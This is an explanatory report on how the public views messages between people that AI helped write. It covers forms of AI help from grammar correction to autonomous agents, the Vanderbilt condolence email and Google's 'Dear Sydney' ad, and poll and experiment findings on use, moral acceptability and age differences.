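# Public distrust of AI-written messages between people: what surveys and experiments show

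## The forms AI help takes in messages between people

AI-mediated communication is communication between people in which a computer system changes, extends or writes messages for the sender, the person in whose name they go out. The messages can be emails, texts, letters, dating profiles or public statements. The system is now usually a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text on request, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. Many people now write to friends, colleagues and customers with this kind of help, and many think less of others who do.

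In 2020, Hancock, Naaman and Levy's *AI-Mediated Communication* set out the definition of the term that later researchers still quote. It requires that the messages pass between people and that the system work on the messages themselves for one of those people. Chatting with Siri or Alexa does not count, because no other person is involved. Spam filters and the ranking of a Facebook feed do not count either, because they shape communication only indirectly. A bot that talks to thousands of voters in a candidate's name could count, since the candidate is using it to reach them.

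### From suggested replies to agents

The simplest forms, auto-correct and predictive text, are old, and hardly anyone minds them. Google's Smart Reply went further by proposing the whole message. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) notes that about a quarter of email replies contain at most 20 words and punctuation marks, and are tedious to type on a phone. The program scored possible answers by how likely each was to follow the incoming email, then offered a few that the user could send with one tap. It chose only from a fixed set of sentences that many people had already written, which the engineers filtered to remove bad grammar and overly familiar phrases ("thanks hon!"). It could therefore accept a Tuesday meeting but not write anything personal. Even so, it soon assisted with 10% of mobile replies in Google's Inbox app.

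Smart Compose, described in *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2019), suggests the rest of a sentence as the user types. The larger change came in May 2023, when Google (2023) announced "Help me write" for Gmail, which produces a full draft from a short request. If the user requests an email demanding a refund for a cancelled flight, for example, the draft includes the flight details from the airline's message. In January 2026 Google began offering this free to all Gmail users, along with one-click replies that imitate the user's own style. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* gives the example of a reply to an aunt who asks whether to bring cake instead of pie.

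*Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) summarises an experiment by Fu and colleagues that compared AI suggestions of single sentences and of entire emails. People who received entire emails became editors and finished sooner, while those who received sentences felt more in control and wrote more original content.

In the newest form of help, the person may not even edit the message. *I've been using an AI agent for a month* (Bhatia, 2026) explains that a chatbot drafts an email, while an agent can look up the relevant facts, write the email and send it. In August 2026 Anthropic gave Claude the ability to send Gmail messages, and one user quoted in TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'* joked that the hard part would be the apology email Claude had to send next. TechRadar's headline also described Claude as sending "without asking for permission", which is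 a bit misleading because, according to Anthropic, the user must approve each message by default, except in a setting called Auto mode. ChatGPT gained a similar feature for texts the same month. It can read a Mac user's message history and write new messages, as AppleInsider's *ChatGPT can now control Messages on the Mac for some reason* (2026) reported with some alarm.

### Five degrees of help with one apology

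"I used AI to write it" can mean very different things. Suppose Maya stayed late at work, missed her friend Tom's birthday dinner, and now owes him an apology.

1. Correcting grammar. Maya writes the apology, and a program changes "you're dinner" to "your dinner". The thoughts and nearly all the words are hers.
2. Rewording. Maya writes "sorry I bailed, work was insane" and asks for something kinder. The model returns three sentences in which she feels terrible and Tom deserved better. She did mean to apologise, but it is less clear that she feels terrible.
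3. Drafting from notes. Maya types "missed dinner, work, feel bad, lunch Saturday?" and the model writes the message. She reads it, cuts a line and adds a joke.
4. Sending a draft unedited. Maya asks for an apology to a friend for missing his birthday, copies the result and sends it. She has contributed one fact and the decision to apologise.
5. Letting an agent reply alone. Tom texts that he was hurt, and an agent with access to Maya's messages answers him while she sleeps. Maya may not even know that she has apologised.

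Two of the dimensions that Hancock and colleagues distinguish apply here. Magnitude, meaning how much of the message the system changes, grows from the first case to the fourth. Autonomy, meaning how far the system acts without the sender's supervision, jumps in the fifth. The two don't always rise together. Maya could write half a page of heartfelt notes and then send the draft without reading it, or she could have an agent deliver a sentence that she wrote herself. A single scale of "how much AI" is therefore a useful simplification.

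The same person also accepts more AI help with some tasks than with others. Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, interviewed 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan, and sorted their positions on twelve tasks into four levels: no AI, ideas or checking only, a draft that the teacher edits, and near-final text. Nine of the teachers accepted drafts or near-final text for lesson planning. Eleven did not use AI at all to encourage or emotionally support students. The sample was small and the study relied on teachers' own accounts, not observation, but these teachers clearly saw planning a lesson and encouraging a student as different kinds of writing.

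### Two public episodes

Objections to AI help are loudest when the message is supposed to carry feeling. Two cases became national news in the United States.

In February 2023 a gunman killed three students and injured five others at Michigan State University. On 16 February the equity, diversity and inclusion office of Peabody College, Vanderbilt University's education school, emailed its community about the shooting. The email urged readers to build "a safe and inclusive environment", mentioned Peabody once, and referred to several recent Michigan shootings when there had been one. Two deans and a graduate assistant signed it. The Los Angeles Times' *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (2023) reported that a note in small print above their names credited the text as a paraphrase from ChatGPT, in the form of an academic citation.

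The Vanderbilt Hustler's *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT* (2023) collected reactions to the email. Laith Kayat, a senior whose sister attended Michigan State, called the use of ChatGPT "disgusting". Bethanie Stauffer, a recent graduate, saw a "sick and twisted irony" in having a computer write about togetherness. Samuel Lu found it hard to take a message seriously when the sender had not taken the time to put real thoughts into words. The email was also generic and wrong on a basic fact, so some of the anger may have been about the writing rather than ChatGPT. But the quality hardly mattered to Joseph Sexton, who said it felt wrong "whether ChatGPT provided a single word or the entire spiel", an objection that would cover a small correction as well as an unread draft. One reader disagreed, commenting under the article that the signatories might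 well have meant every word and only used ChatGPT as a starting point.

Associate Dean Nicole Joseph apologised the next day and called the use of ChatGPT poor judgment. The college's dean, Camilla Benbow, said the email had skipped the usual layers of review and missed the need for "personal connection and empathy" (CBS News, *Vanderbilt apologizes for ChatGPT-generated letter on Michigan State shooting*). The Vanderbilt Hustler (2023) later reported that Joseph and Assistant Dean Hasina Mohyuddin stepped back from their posts on 18 February and returned on 11 April. Readers knew the office had used ChatGPT only because it had told them.

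The second case involved a fictional message in "Dear Sydney", a television advertisement Google ran during the 2024 Paris Olympics. In it, a father wants to help his young daughter write to her hero, the hurdler Sydney McLaughlin-Levrone. He asks Gemini for a letter "telling Sydney how inspiring she is" that also mentions the girl's plan to break McLaughlin-Levrone's world record one day, and Gemini writes it.

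Linda Holmes, a critic at the broadcaster NPR, made the fullest case against the ad. Holmes (2024), in *The antithesis of the Olympics*, typed the father's request into Gemini and found the result boring, but her main objection did not depend on the letter's quality. She argued that a fan letter is a gift, that its value lies in the child's own voice, misspellings included, and that nobody needs one to be "just right". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Google's Olympics ad was designed to be uplifting*, reported that Shelly Palmer, a media professor at Syracuse University, objected that the father was teaching his daughter to rely on AI for a skill she ought to learn. The same article quoted a Reddit user who admitted to "judging the dad hard".

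Google replied that Gemini was only offering a starting point. Some viewers accepted this, pointing out that the advertisement includes the words "draft to get you started", as Axios' *Google Olympics ad sparks new ire over generative AI* (2024) noted. The girl never appears to edit the draft, however, so viewers had to decide for themselves whether Gemini was providing a starting point or the whole letter. On 2 August, a week after the first broadcast, Google took the advertisement out of its Olympics television rotation but left it on YouTube. *Google scraps its Olympic Gemini ad after viewers revolt* (Webster, 2024) also reported that the testing firm System1 had given it 4.4 out of 5.9, a strong score by the firm's standards. That score estimates how much an advertisement will help a brand, so it doesn't show that viewers approved of the letter, but it does suggest that the people who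 complained online were not a fair sample of the audience.

The condolence email, the fan letter and Maya's apology are all socio-relational tasks, meaning tasks done for the sake of the relationship between people. The refund request in Google's airline example is not, and it does not appear to have prompted any angry columns.

### Five attitudes that surveys blur

The complaints above differed. Holmes disliked the text, Palmer thought the father had acted wrongly, and the Reddit user thought less of him as a person. A message like Maya's apology raises at least five separate questions. Has she used AI to write to a friend? Would she be willing to? Do people say it is acceptable, meaning right or permissible? What does Tom think of Maya if he finds out? Does Tom trust the text, believing that she is sorry and will turn up on Saturday?

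The same person may accept some forms of AI help and refuse others. The technology writer M.G. Siegler lets several agents manage his inbox and decide which emails deserve his attention. They also draft replies, which he always rejects. In *Blame My AI Agent* (2026), he explains that the drafts aren't bad, but that he wants to know what goes out in his name.

Recipients also judge a message separately from its sender. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend's hasty, typo-filled message, which you can find annoying while still regarding the friend as caring. The paper also cites experiments in which arguments presented as AI-generated persuaded people as much as arguments presented as human, even though participants rated the AI source as less trustworthy. So if a poll finds that most people call AI-written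 apologies wrong, we can't infer how many people send them or how harshly Tom will judge Maya.

### How researchers measure them

Polls suit the first three questions. To study Tom's opinion of Maya, researchers mostly use vignette experiments, in which participants judge an invented situation and one detail varies at random between groups. In the first of their two studies, Khadpe and colleagues asked people to imagine planning a neighbourhood event with a friend called John. The event goes badly, and John sends a text that either apologises or blames the participant. Half of the participants also saw a label stating that "parts of this message were written with the help of AI", which made four groups of about 30 people each.

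ChatGPT had written all of John's messages, including the ones without a label. Since the wording was identical, any difference between the groups came from what participants believed about the writing. Researchers use this design to isolate the disclosure penalty, the drop in readers' opinion of a sender when they learn that AI helped with a message whose wording is unchanged. The design is less realistic because John isn't a real friend of the participants, and real messages rarely arrive with a label. The label is also vague, since it fits anything from a reworded sentence to a nearly complete draft.

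The participants were paid volunteers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. Random assignment keeps the comparison between groups fair even with volunteers, although the penalty might be larger or smaller in the whole population. Recruitment matters much more in a poll that estimates what share of a country approves of something, because the poll doesn't compare randomly assigned groups.

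In a probability panel, the pollster picks people at random, for example from a list of home addresses, and invites them to join. Nearly everyone has a known chance of selection, which lets the pollster calculate a margin of error. In an opt-in panel, people sign themselves up, often for small payments, and the pollster then weights the answers to match the population on traits such as age, sex and education. Weighting can't correct for traits that nobody measured, which is a particular worry with questions about AI. People who volunteer for online surveys are probably more at ease with computers than others of the same age and education, and may well use chatbots more.

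## What national polls find about writing to others with AI

YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) gives the most direct national figures on AI-written messages. On 1–5 April 2026, YouGov, a polling company that surveys an opt-in panel, asked 1,082 American adult citizens whether they had ever used AI for various tasks, including "Write an email to someone". Of those who saw that item, 20% had done so, 23% had not but would consider it, 52% had not and would not consider it, and 5% were unsure.

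A majority therefore ruled out something that Gmail had offered free to all its users since January. Fewer people, 42%, ruled out asking AI for health advice, which is arguably riskier. Of the 23 tasks on the list, more people ruled out only companionship (69%) and generating poetry or lyrics (56%), and exactly as many ruled out help with coding. People may rule out coding because they never write code, but that can't explain the result for emails, since only 3% of Americans told YouGov in August 2025 that they never write any.

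YouGov gives a margin of error of 3.9 points for the whole April sample, which means that about 19 in 20 random samples of that size would give a result within 3.9 points of the true figure. The margin for the email question is nearly 5 points, because YouGov showed each person a random 15 of the 23 tasks and only about 700 people saw this one. Neither margin includes any error that comes from who volunteers for the panel.

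In YouGov's *AI Uses*, an earlier poll with the same question, 20% had also used AI to write an email, but only 44% ruled it out and 29% would consider it. The 8-point rise in refusals since then is slightly more than chance would normally produce if the two samples were similar in size. Over the same period, the share who had used AI to look up an answer rose from 51% to 60%. So it seems that more people now use AI to look things up but not to write emails, and that some who were open to using it for emails have decided against it.

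YouGov also asked in April how people use AI when they write. About 41% of adults used it for help with writing at least rarely, most commonly for research and ideas. Of those, 45% had it reword sentences, 22% had it produce entire documents or messages that they then edited, and 14% (about 6% of all adults) had sent entire documents or messages without editing them. Some of that last group will have sent reports rather than messages, so if people answered candidly, the share of Americans who have sent another person an unedited AI message is probably below 6%.

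### Letting AI answer alone

A later poll asked about the most extreme of the five degrees of help, the agent that replies while Maya sleeps. On 26–29 June 2026, YouGov asked 1,126 adult citizens what they would let AI do without human review or oversight. 28% would definitely or probably let AI handle their phone calls and messages and reply for them. This tied with negotiating the price of a major purchase as the most popular of the tasks YouGov asked adults in general about. By comparison, 65% definitely would not let AI fly a passenger plane they were on.

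In June, 28% said they would let AI reply unsupervised. That question was about willingness, so the fairer comparison is with the 43% who in April either had used AI to write an email or would consider it, rather than the 20% who had ever done so. Willingness does seem to drop when nobody checks the text, as one would expect. The June question also covers many situations, so someone could say yes while thinking of sales calls, appointment reminders and delivery drivers, and still be horrified at the idea of an agent answering a hurt friend.

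British answers are similar. In December 2025, 72% of UK adults told YouGov that they would not trust AI to act on their behalf without approval. The question was about actions of every kind, not just writing messages.

### Why estimates of use run from 20% to 45%

Other pollsters found more people writing with AI than YouGov did, and found them earlier. In July 2025, 34% of American adults had used AI to write emails, according to AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (2025). AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 1,437 people from a probability panel, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. A few weeks later, the polling company Verasight found 45%, as reported in *At home, people mostly use AI for writing and recommendations* (2025).

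| Pollster | Date | Use of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2026 | "Write an email to someone" | 20% |
| AP-NORC | July 2025 | Writing emails | 34% |
| Verasight | July–August 2025 | "Writing or editing personal messages, emails, or social media posts" | 45% |
| YouGov | April 2026 | Help with writing of any kind, at least rarely | 41% |

Verasight describes the 45% as a share of American adults, but it probably put the question only to people who had already said they used AI. Verasight's *Six in ten Americans used an AI chatbot in the past month* (2025) reports 1,509 survey participants, but 993 answered this question. Of those 993, 10% said they did not use AI in their personal lives, which is implausibly low given that four in ten of the full sample had not used a chatbot in the past month. If only AI users were asked, the share among all adults is 45% × 993 ÷ 1,509, or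 about 30%, which is close to AP-NORC's figure.

A figure in YouGov's *One in three workers in Britain say they are using AI* is easy to misread in the same way. Among workers who use AI on the job, 46% have it write letters or emails for them. About a third of all workers use AI on the job, so the share among all workers is about 15%.

Wording accounts for some of the remaining gap. "Write an email to someone" suggests that AI does the writing, so a person who had it fix one sentence could reasonably answer no. Verasight's "writing or editing" covers that person and anyone who has used AI to edit a Facebook post. But broader wording can't explain the whole gap. In the April YouGov poll, only 24% had used AI to "Draft or proofread written content," which is broader than any question about email.

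The form of the question may matter as much. When YouGov asked in that same poll how often people used AI for help with writing, 41% said they did, including the 18% of respondents who chose "Rarely". Someone who tried it twice can easily pick "Rarely", but may not remember it when going through a list of 15 tasks. Because there are many occasional users, a question that catches them will produce a much higher figure than one that misses them. AP-NORC also seems to have asked about frequency, since it published how many times a day people used AI for some tasks.

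If volunteers use AI more than other people do, an opt-in panel should give a higher estimate than a probability panel. But YouGov's opt-in panel gave the lowest estimate, nine months after AP-NORC's probability panel gave 34%, so the type of panel does not seem to explain the difference.

The panel a poll uses can make a large difference to its results. In the British report *Large Language Models in the UK* (July 2026), Enock and Margetts questioned 2,002 adults in December 2025 through Prolific, which Khadpe and colleagues also used for their experiment on John's apology. Prolific matched the sample to the population by age, gender and region, but 93% of participants had used a language model, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC that Enock and Margetts cite. The likely reason is that 59% of the Prolific participants had a degree and 89% rated their own digital skills as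 good or very good.

Enock and Margetts asked participants to place themselves on a 100-point scale from more harms than benefits to more benefits than harms. People who used language models at least weekly scored nearly 19 points higher than the rest, after allowing for age, gender, education and politics. A sample with too many users will therefore overstate how favorably the public views AI, as well as how much the public uses it.

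The evidence suggests that about a fifth to a third of American adults have used AI to write emails or messages. The share who had AI do most of the writing is probably closer to a fifth. Use also differs widely between younger and older adults.

### Whether more people are writing with AI

YouGov asked about using AI for help with writing in two polls. In *Writing and AI* (2025), a survey of 1,147 adult citizens on 27–29 August 2025, 60% said they never used AI to help them write. By April 2026 the figure had fallen six points to 54%.

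Both figures have a margin of error, however: 4.2 points in August and 3.9 in April. The margin on the difference between them is larger than either. To find it, we square the two margins, add them and take the square root:

√(4.2² + 3.9²) = √32.85 ≈ 5.7 points

Adding the two polls' margins of error, which gives 8.1 points, would overstate the uncertainty, because it is unlikely that both polls were far off in opposite directions. The fall was 6 points, a third of a point more than the margin of error for the change, so the true change could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 12 points.

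The 6-point gap may exceed the margin of error only because of rounding. If the exact results were 59.6% and 54.4%, YouGov would still report 60% and 54%, but the gap would be 5.2 points, which is within the margin.

Part of the six-point change went to "Not sure", which rose from 3% to 6%. The share who used AI for writing at least rarely rose from 37% to 41%, which is well within the margin of error. The two polls are therefore consistent with rapid growth in AI-assisted writing, but also with almost no growth and a few more people becoming unsure what counts as AI.

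Among people who write with AI, the share who had sent entire documents or messages unedited rose from 8% to 14%. This rise is also uncertain, because only about 450 people answered the question in each poll, so the margin of error on the difference is roughly five and a half points. If the rise is real, it matters to recipients, because critics of "Dear Sydney" found unedited drafts the hardest kind of AI help to forgive.

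AI use in general has clearly grown. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that 49% of 5,119 adults surveyed in February 2026 used chatbots. The survey was run by Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan institute with a probability panel. In August 2024, Pew had found that 33% of adults had ever used one. Pew changed the wording slightly between the two surveys, but a 16-point rise is far larger than sampling error. The rise doesn't show that people increasingly use chatbots to write to each other.

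### What people call morally acceptable

For *AI Technologies* (2023), YouGov also asked 1,000 adult citizens on 14–20 August 2023 whether it was always, sometimes or never morally acceptable to use AI for various purposes, including writing an email to a colleague and writing a recommendation letter. It repeated the question with 1,043 people on 19–21 March 2024 for *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024).

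| Use of AI | Wave | Always | Sometimes | Never | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email to a colleague | August 2023 | 14% | 38% | 27% | 21% |
| Email to a colleague | March 2024 | 14% | 42% | 28% | 16% |
| Recommendation letter | August 2023 | 12% | 29% | 37% | 22% |
| Recommendation letter | March 2024 | 13% | 37% | 33% | 17% |

Opinions on the email hardly changed. The share who found it at least sometimes acceptable rose from 52% to 56%, and the share who found it never acceptable rose from 27% to 28%. For the letter, the share who found it at least sometimes acceptable rose more, from 41% to 50%. In 2023 YouGov asked each person about only 10 of the 20 purposes, so about 500 people judged each one, and the margin of error on a difference between the waves is about 6.5 points. The 9-point gain for the letter is therefore probably real. The share who called the letter never acceptable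 fell by only 4 points, so much of the gain came from people who had been unsure.

By March 2024, the two uses were in the middle of YouGov's list. About as many people objected to the email (28%) as to AI news summaries (27%), and about as many objected to the letter (33%) as to help with homework (32%). Far more people, 69%, said it was never acceptable to impersonate another person's voice or appearance. So most people didn't see AI-written correspondence as a kind of impersonation, although a recommendation letter written by a model arguably comes fairly close.

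"Sometimes" was the most common answer for both uses in March 2024, but it is hard to interpret because people who chose it could disagree about most actual emails. One person may mean that AI can correct the spelling, another that AI can write everything if the email is only about a meeting room, and a third that using AI is fine if the colleague knows.

The waves are also only seven months apart, and the second is now more than two and a half years old. According to Gottfried and colleagues, 23% of American adults had used ChatGPT in early 2024, and 44% were using it in February 2026. Many people who answered YouGov in 2024 were judging a tool they had never tried. They may have become more tolerant since then, or less tolerant after receiving many AI-written emails.

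Moral objection doesn't seem to explain most refusals to have AI write to others. In 2024, 28% thought it was never acceptable to have AI write to a colleague, while in 2026, 52% would not consider having it write to someone. The questions and years differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many people don't want the help. Gottfried and colleagues found something similar among the half of adults who don't use chatbots at all. Of these, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using them, and 54% gave worry about their personal information. Only 3% gave fear of being judged by others as a major reason, and 11% as a minor one. That question was about chatbots in general, so people might worry much more about a friend finding out that a chatbot wrote their condolences.

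### What people expect for relationships

Americans' unease about AI extends to human relationships more broadly. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) draws on a Pew survey of 5,023 adults, conducted 9–15 June 2025 with a margin of error of 1.6 points. Respondents were asked how the increased use of AI in society would affect people's ability to "form meaningful relationships with other people". Half expected AI to make people worse at this, 5% expected it to make them better, a quarter expected no difference, and 20% were not sure (Pew Research Center, 2025).

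Pew asked the same about three other abilities. About as many people expected creative thinking to get worse (53%) as expected this of relationships, but 16% expected creative thinking to improve. For solving problems, 38% expected decline and 29% improvement. Only one in twenty expected relationships to improve, though anyone who believed that AI helps shy or clumsy writers say what they mean would have had some reason to choose "better".

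However, the question doesn't mention messages, and respondents may have been thinking of other things, such as people confiding in a chatbot instead of a friend. The answers are evidence of general attitudes toward AI, but only weak evidence of what people would think of an AI-written apology they received.

A year later, in Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which 1,690 adults answered on 18–19 June, 73% agreed that "AI threatens human connection and authentic relationships". The difference from Pew's 50% doesn't show that worry rose, because the two surveys offered different answers. Verasight asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, with no middle option, and people tend to agree with statements in polls. Pew offered "neither" and "not sure", and 45% of its respondents chose one of them. People with those views had to pick a side in Verasight's survey, and many evidently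 picked the worried one.

People worry much less about their own relationships. In February 2026 Gottfried and colleagues asked chatbot users whether chatbots helped or hurt "Your relationships with other people", and 72% saw no effect, 13% saw some help and 15% some harm. Pew's other question was about society in the future and went to everybody, while this one was about the present and went only to users. People who fear for their relationships may also avoid chatbots. But a similar gap appeared when Pew asked all adults about society and themselves at once. 40% expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, and 31% expected a negative impact on themselves. Some of the worry about relationships seems to be about what other people will do with AI.

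In Enock and Margetts's British survey, the closest question to this subject was about trust in language models. About 38% of participants trusted them at least somewhat for information on personal relationships, compared with 63% to 71% for elections, health, legal matters, climate change and public services. The question was about taking a chatbot's advice rather than reading a friend's AI-assisted text, but the answers suggest that even a sample with many AI users thinks the technology has less to offer on relationships.

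### Questions that these polls left out

The polls contain little about messages between people who care about each other. Gottfried and colleagues asked about nine uses of chatbots, from medical advice to companionship, but not about writing to someone. Enock and Margetts put "generating text" in one item with coding and factual searches, so the answers don't distinguish people who use AI to write personal messages from people who use it to look up facts. Verasight did mention personal messages, but grouped them with emails and social media posts.

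None of these pollsters asked specifically about personal messages such as an apology, a condolence note or a message to a partner. YouGov's moral questions covered a colleague's email and a recommendation letter, which are less intimate. Its April 2026 question about email described the recipient only as "someone", who could be a landlord or a grieving relative.

The questions about acceptability also don't specify how much help the AI gave. YouGov asked people who write with AI whether they reword sentences or send whole drafts unedited, but it combined documents with messages. It never asked the public which of these uses of AI is acceptable in a personal message. So the polls don't show whether most Americans would start objecting to Maya's apology at the corrected "you're", the kinder rewording or the unread draft.

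The largest gap in the polls concerns the people who receive AI-written messages. Pew asked how people would react on learning that AI had written a political candidate's speech, but not a friend's letter. YouGov asked how well people thought they could detect AI writing, but not whether they had ever suspected a friend or relative of sending it, or whether they would want to be told. Pollsters may already have some of these answers, since YouGov left 58 questions from its April 2026 survey out of its published results. In the published results, no pollster asked people in Tom's position what they would think of Maya.

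## How the answers differ with age

Young adults use AI for writing much more than older people do. In August 2025, 43% of adults under 30 told YouGov that they never used it to help them write, compared with 76% of those aged 65 and older. In April 2026, the figures were 39% and 79%. In AP-NORC's July 2025 poll, about half of adults under 30 used AI to help write emails, compared with 34% of all adults. AP-NORC interviewed extra people under 30, for a total of 386, but the margin of error for that group is still 6.6 points.

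Adults under 30 are among the heaviest users of AI, but they are often among the harshest judges of other people's use of it in paintings, songs and films. There is much less evidence about how they judge its use in messages.

### Who would let AI write an email

The full tables of the April 2026 poll by YouGov show where the age gap lies.

| YouGov, April 2026 | 18–29 | 30–44 | 45–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
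| Have used AI to write an email to someone | 27% | 27% | 22% | 4% |
| Would not consider it for that | 43% | 43% | 48% | 74% |
| Would not consider it to draft or proofread | 34% | 36% | 37% | 50% |
| Would not consider it to translate text | 35% | 24% | 28% | 31% |
| Would not consider it to look up an answer | 24% | 19% | 18% | 21% |
| Never use AI to help them write | 39% | 39% | 57% | 79% |

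Between 130 and 215 people in each age group answered each question about a task, so those figures have a margin of error of roughly 9 to 11 points. On emails, that margin is too wide to separate the three groups under 65 from one another, but people over 65 clearly differ from the rest.

People over 65 are about as willing as people under 30 to use AI to look up an answer or translate something. Half of the older group rule it out for drafting or proofreading, but three quarters rule it out for an email to someone. Proofreading is a milder kind of help, which may explain part of that difference. Still, many older people who would accept help with a document seem not to want it when they are writing to another person.

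Among people who write with AI, under-30s are more likely to use it for ideas (67%, against about 45% of those aged 30 to 64). But they are about as likely as the next two age groups to have sent entire documents or messages without editing them (16%, against 15% in each of those groups). Only 38 people over 65 wrote with AI, too few for YouGov to publish their answers.

In other countries too, young people use AI more than older people, according to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), but its survey questions were about AI in general, not messages.

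### Who minds when AI made it

Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* reports a June 2025 survey that asked Americans to imagine learning that AI had made a painting they really liked. Among adults under 30, 66% said they would like it less, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and older. For a song, the figures were 53% and 26%. The question resembles an experiment on the disclosure penalty, but respondents were predicting their own reactions, and their predictions may be wrong.

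Younger people also object more to some uses of AI in film-making. When YouGov asked which uses were unacceptable, 64% of under-30s objected to AI-made trailers, compared with 31% of those over 65, and 49% objected to using AI to dub films into another language, compared with 17%. Older people objected more to re-creating dead actors, with 66% of the oldest group and 52% of the youngest finding it unacceptable.

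Young adults are also more pessimistic about AI in general, though part of the gap comes from older people being unsure more often. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) gives the age figures from the February 2026 survey by Gottfried and colleagues. Of adults under 30, 48% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of those 65 and older. But 21% of the oldest group were unsure, compared with 8% of the youngest. If we leave out unsure respondents, the shares become 52% and 44%, and the gap shrinks from 13 points to 8. For AI's effect on people personally, the same calculation shrinks the gap from 9 points (37% against 28%) to about 3.

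People can object to AI paintings and songs for different reasons than they object to AI messages. A listener usually doesn't know the musician, and may object to an AI song because it threatens musicians' jobs or took no skill to make. Tom knows Maya, and wants some sign in her apology that she is sorry. So someone could easily hate AI music and not care who wrote a text about lunch, or the reverse.

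Young adults may also judge AI art more harshly because more of them make art. In August 2025, 48% of under-30s told YouGov that they never wrote poetry or songs, against 80% of those over 65. If making something makes people less tolerant of the AI version, the age gap should be small for messages, because almost everybody writes them. Between 71% and 79% of every age group wrote text messages daily. This explanation is a guess, but a pollster could test it by comparing people of the same age who do and don't write songs.

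### Age and messages

In the June 2025 survey, the scenario closest to a message was a political candidate's speech, and Pew Research Center's article mentions no age gap for it. *Gen Z believes using AI is making their colleagues dumb and lazy* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports on a survey led by the Wharton business school. Nearly 80% of Generation Z, roughly those born from the late 1990s onwards, believed that AI was making people lazier, while their own use had grown. This belief comes close to a judgement of the sender, but a figure for one generation can't show whether older people judge senders less harshly.

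The experiments are less useful for comparing age groups than one would hope. Diamond (2024), in *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages*, showed 26 people 18 short text messages each, on subjects such as gossip, advice and plans to meet. Each person saw a third of the messages with a note that AI had helped, a third with a note that it hadn't, and a third with no note. They rated each message from 0 to 10 for tone, clarity and how well the writer had conveyed the intended meaning. The notes made no statistically significant difference to the ratings.

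Most of the participants were university students in science and technology, and Diamond suggested that they might be early adopters who were more favourable to AI than the wider public. Their tolerance would then either spread to everyone or fade as they became disenchanted. The study can't test this idea because it had no comparison group of older people. It was also too small to rule out a penalty for the AI note. Ratings of clarity were 0.33 points lower with that note than with the note denying AI help, and the data are compatible with a drop of up to 0.84 points. Participants also didn't rate the sender, who was the target of much of the Vanderbilt students' anger.

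In a larger experiment, *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), participants judged an imagined message sender called Alex, then gave their age, their familiarity with generative AI and their own use of chatbots. With enough participants, researchers could use answers like these to test whether a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old who use chatbots equally often think equally badly of Alex.

In August 2025, 62% of under-30s thought they could detect AI writing very or somewhat well, compared with 19% of those over 65 (YouGov). People who believe they can spot AI text will presumably suspect it more often, so young adults could distrust more of the messages they receive even if they judge each suspected AI message no more harshly than older people do.

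### Stage of life, generation or familiarity

Three explanations for the age gaps come up most often. If the gaps come from stage of life, today's 25-year-olds will answer more like today's 50-year-olds once they have similar jobs, families and correspondence. If the gaps come from generation, today's 25-year-olds will keep their present views as they age, because those views come from growing up when they did. If the gaps come from familiarity with the tools, age itself hardly matters, and older people will answer more like the young as they use chatbots more.

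Stage of life affects what people write. In August 2025, a quarter of under-30s wrote papers for a class at least weekly, compared with 1% of those over 65. Most older people have also left work. Only 29 of the 214 people over 65 in YouGov's April 2026 poll answered its question for employed people. Students and retired people therefore have different reasons to use ChatGPT.

Work and study don't fully explain the age gap in AI use. Pew Research Center found that among employed adults, 41% of those under 30 and 43% of those aged 30 to 49 used chatbots for tasks at work, compared with 29% of those aged 50 to 64 and 18% of those 65 and older. If retirement were the cause, the gap should be much smaller among people with jobs. Young adults also use AI a lot outside work. In August 2025, NORC found that 30% of them never used it in their personal lives, while 53% never used it at a workplace.

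Older people also write emails more often. YouGov found that 46% of people over 65 wrote emails daily, compared with 29% of people under 30. But the two groups may write to different people. An email from a 22-year-old may well go to a professor, a landlord or an employer, while one from a 70-year-old may go to an old friend. If so, both groups could think that AI is fine for emails to landlords and wrong for emails to friends, and still give very different answers about "an email to someone".

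Writing skill doesn't seem to be the reason either. In the same August 2025 poll, YouGov found that people who rated themselves good writers were about as likely never to use AI as people who rated themselves bad writers.

Familiarity with chatbots explains how much people use them better than it explains what they think of them. By February 2026, two thirds of adults under 30 had heard a lot about chatbots, compared with a fifth of those over 65, and 31% were extremely or very confident in using them, compared with 6%. Yet the young are the most negative about chatbots, even among users. A fifth of all adults under 30 told Pew Research Center that chatbots hurt their creativity. Since two thirds of them use chatbots, that is about 30% of users, compared with about 10% of users over 65.

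The best evidence on how familiarity with AI affects people's feelings about using it for personal messages comes from vignette experiments by Danielle Hass, a professor at Kennesaw State University. Participants who had used AI before felt just as guilty about using it to write these messages as those who hadn't, according to ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026). This suggests that practice alone won't make people comfortable sending such messages, but it doesn't show how experienced users judge the ones they receive.

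The British survey by Enock and Margetts seems to show the opposite, because weekly users of language models saw more benefit in them than other people of the same age did. Both findings can be true, as a 25-year-old who uses ChatGPT every day may like AI more than one who avoids it, while 25-year-olds as a group are warier than 70-year-olds. It is also hard to tell whether using AI makes people like it, since people who already like it are more likely to use it.

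### What repeated surveys can add

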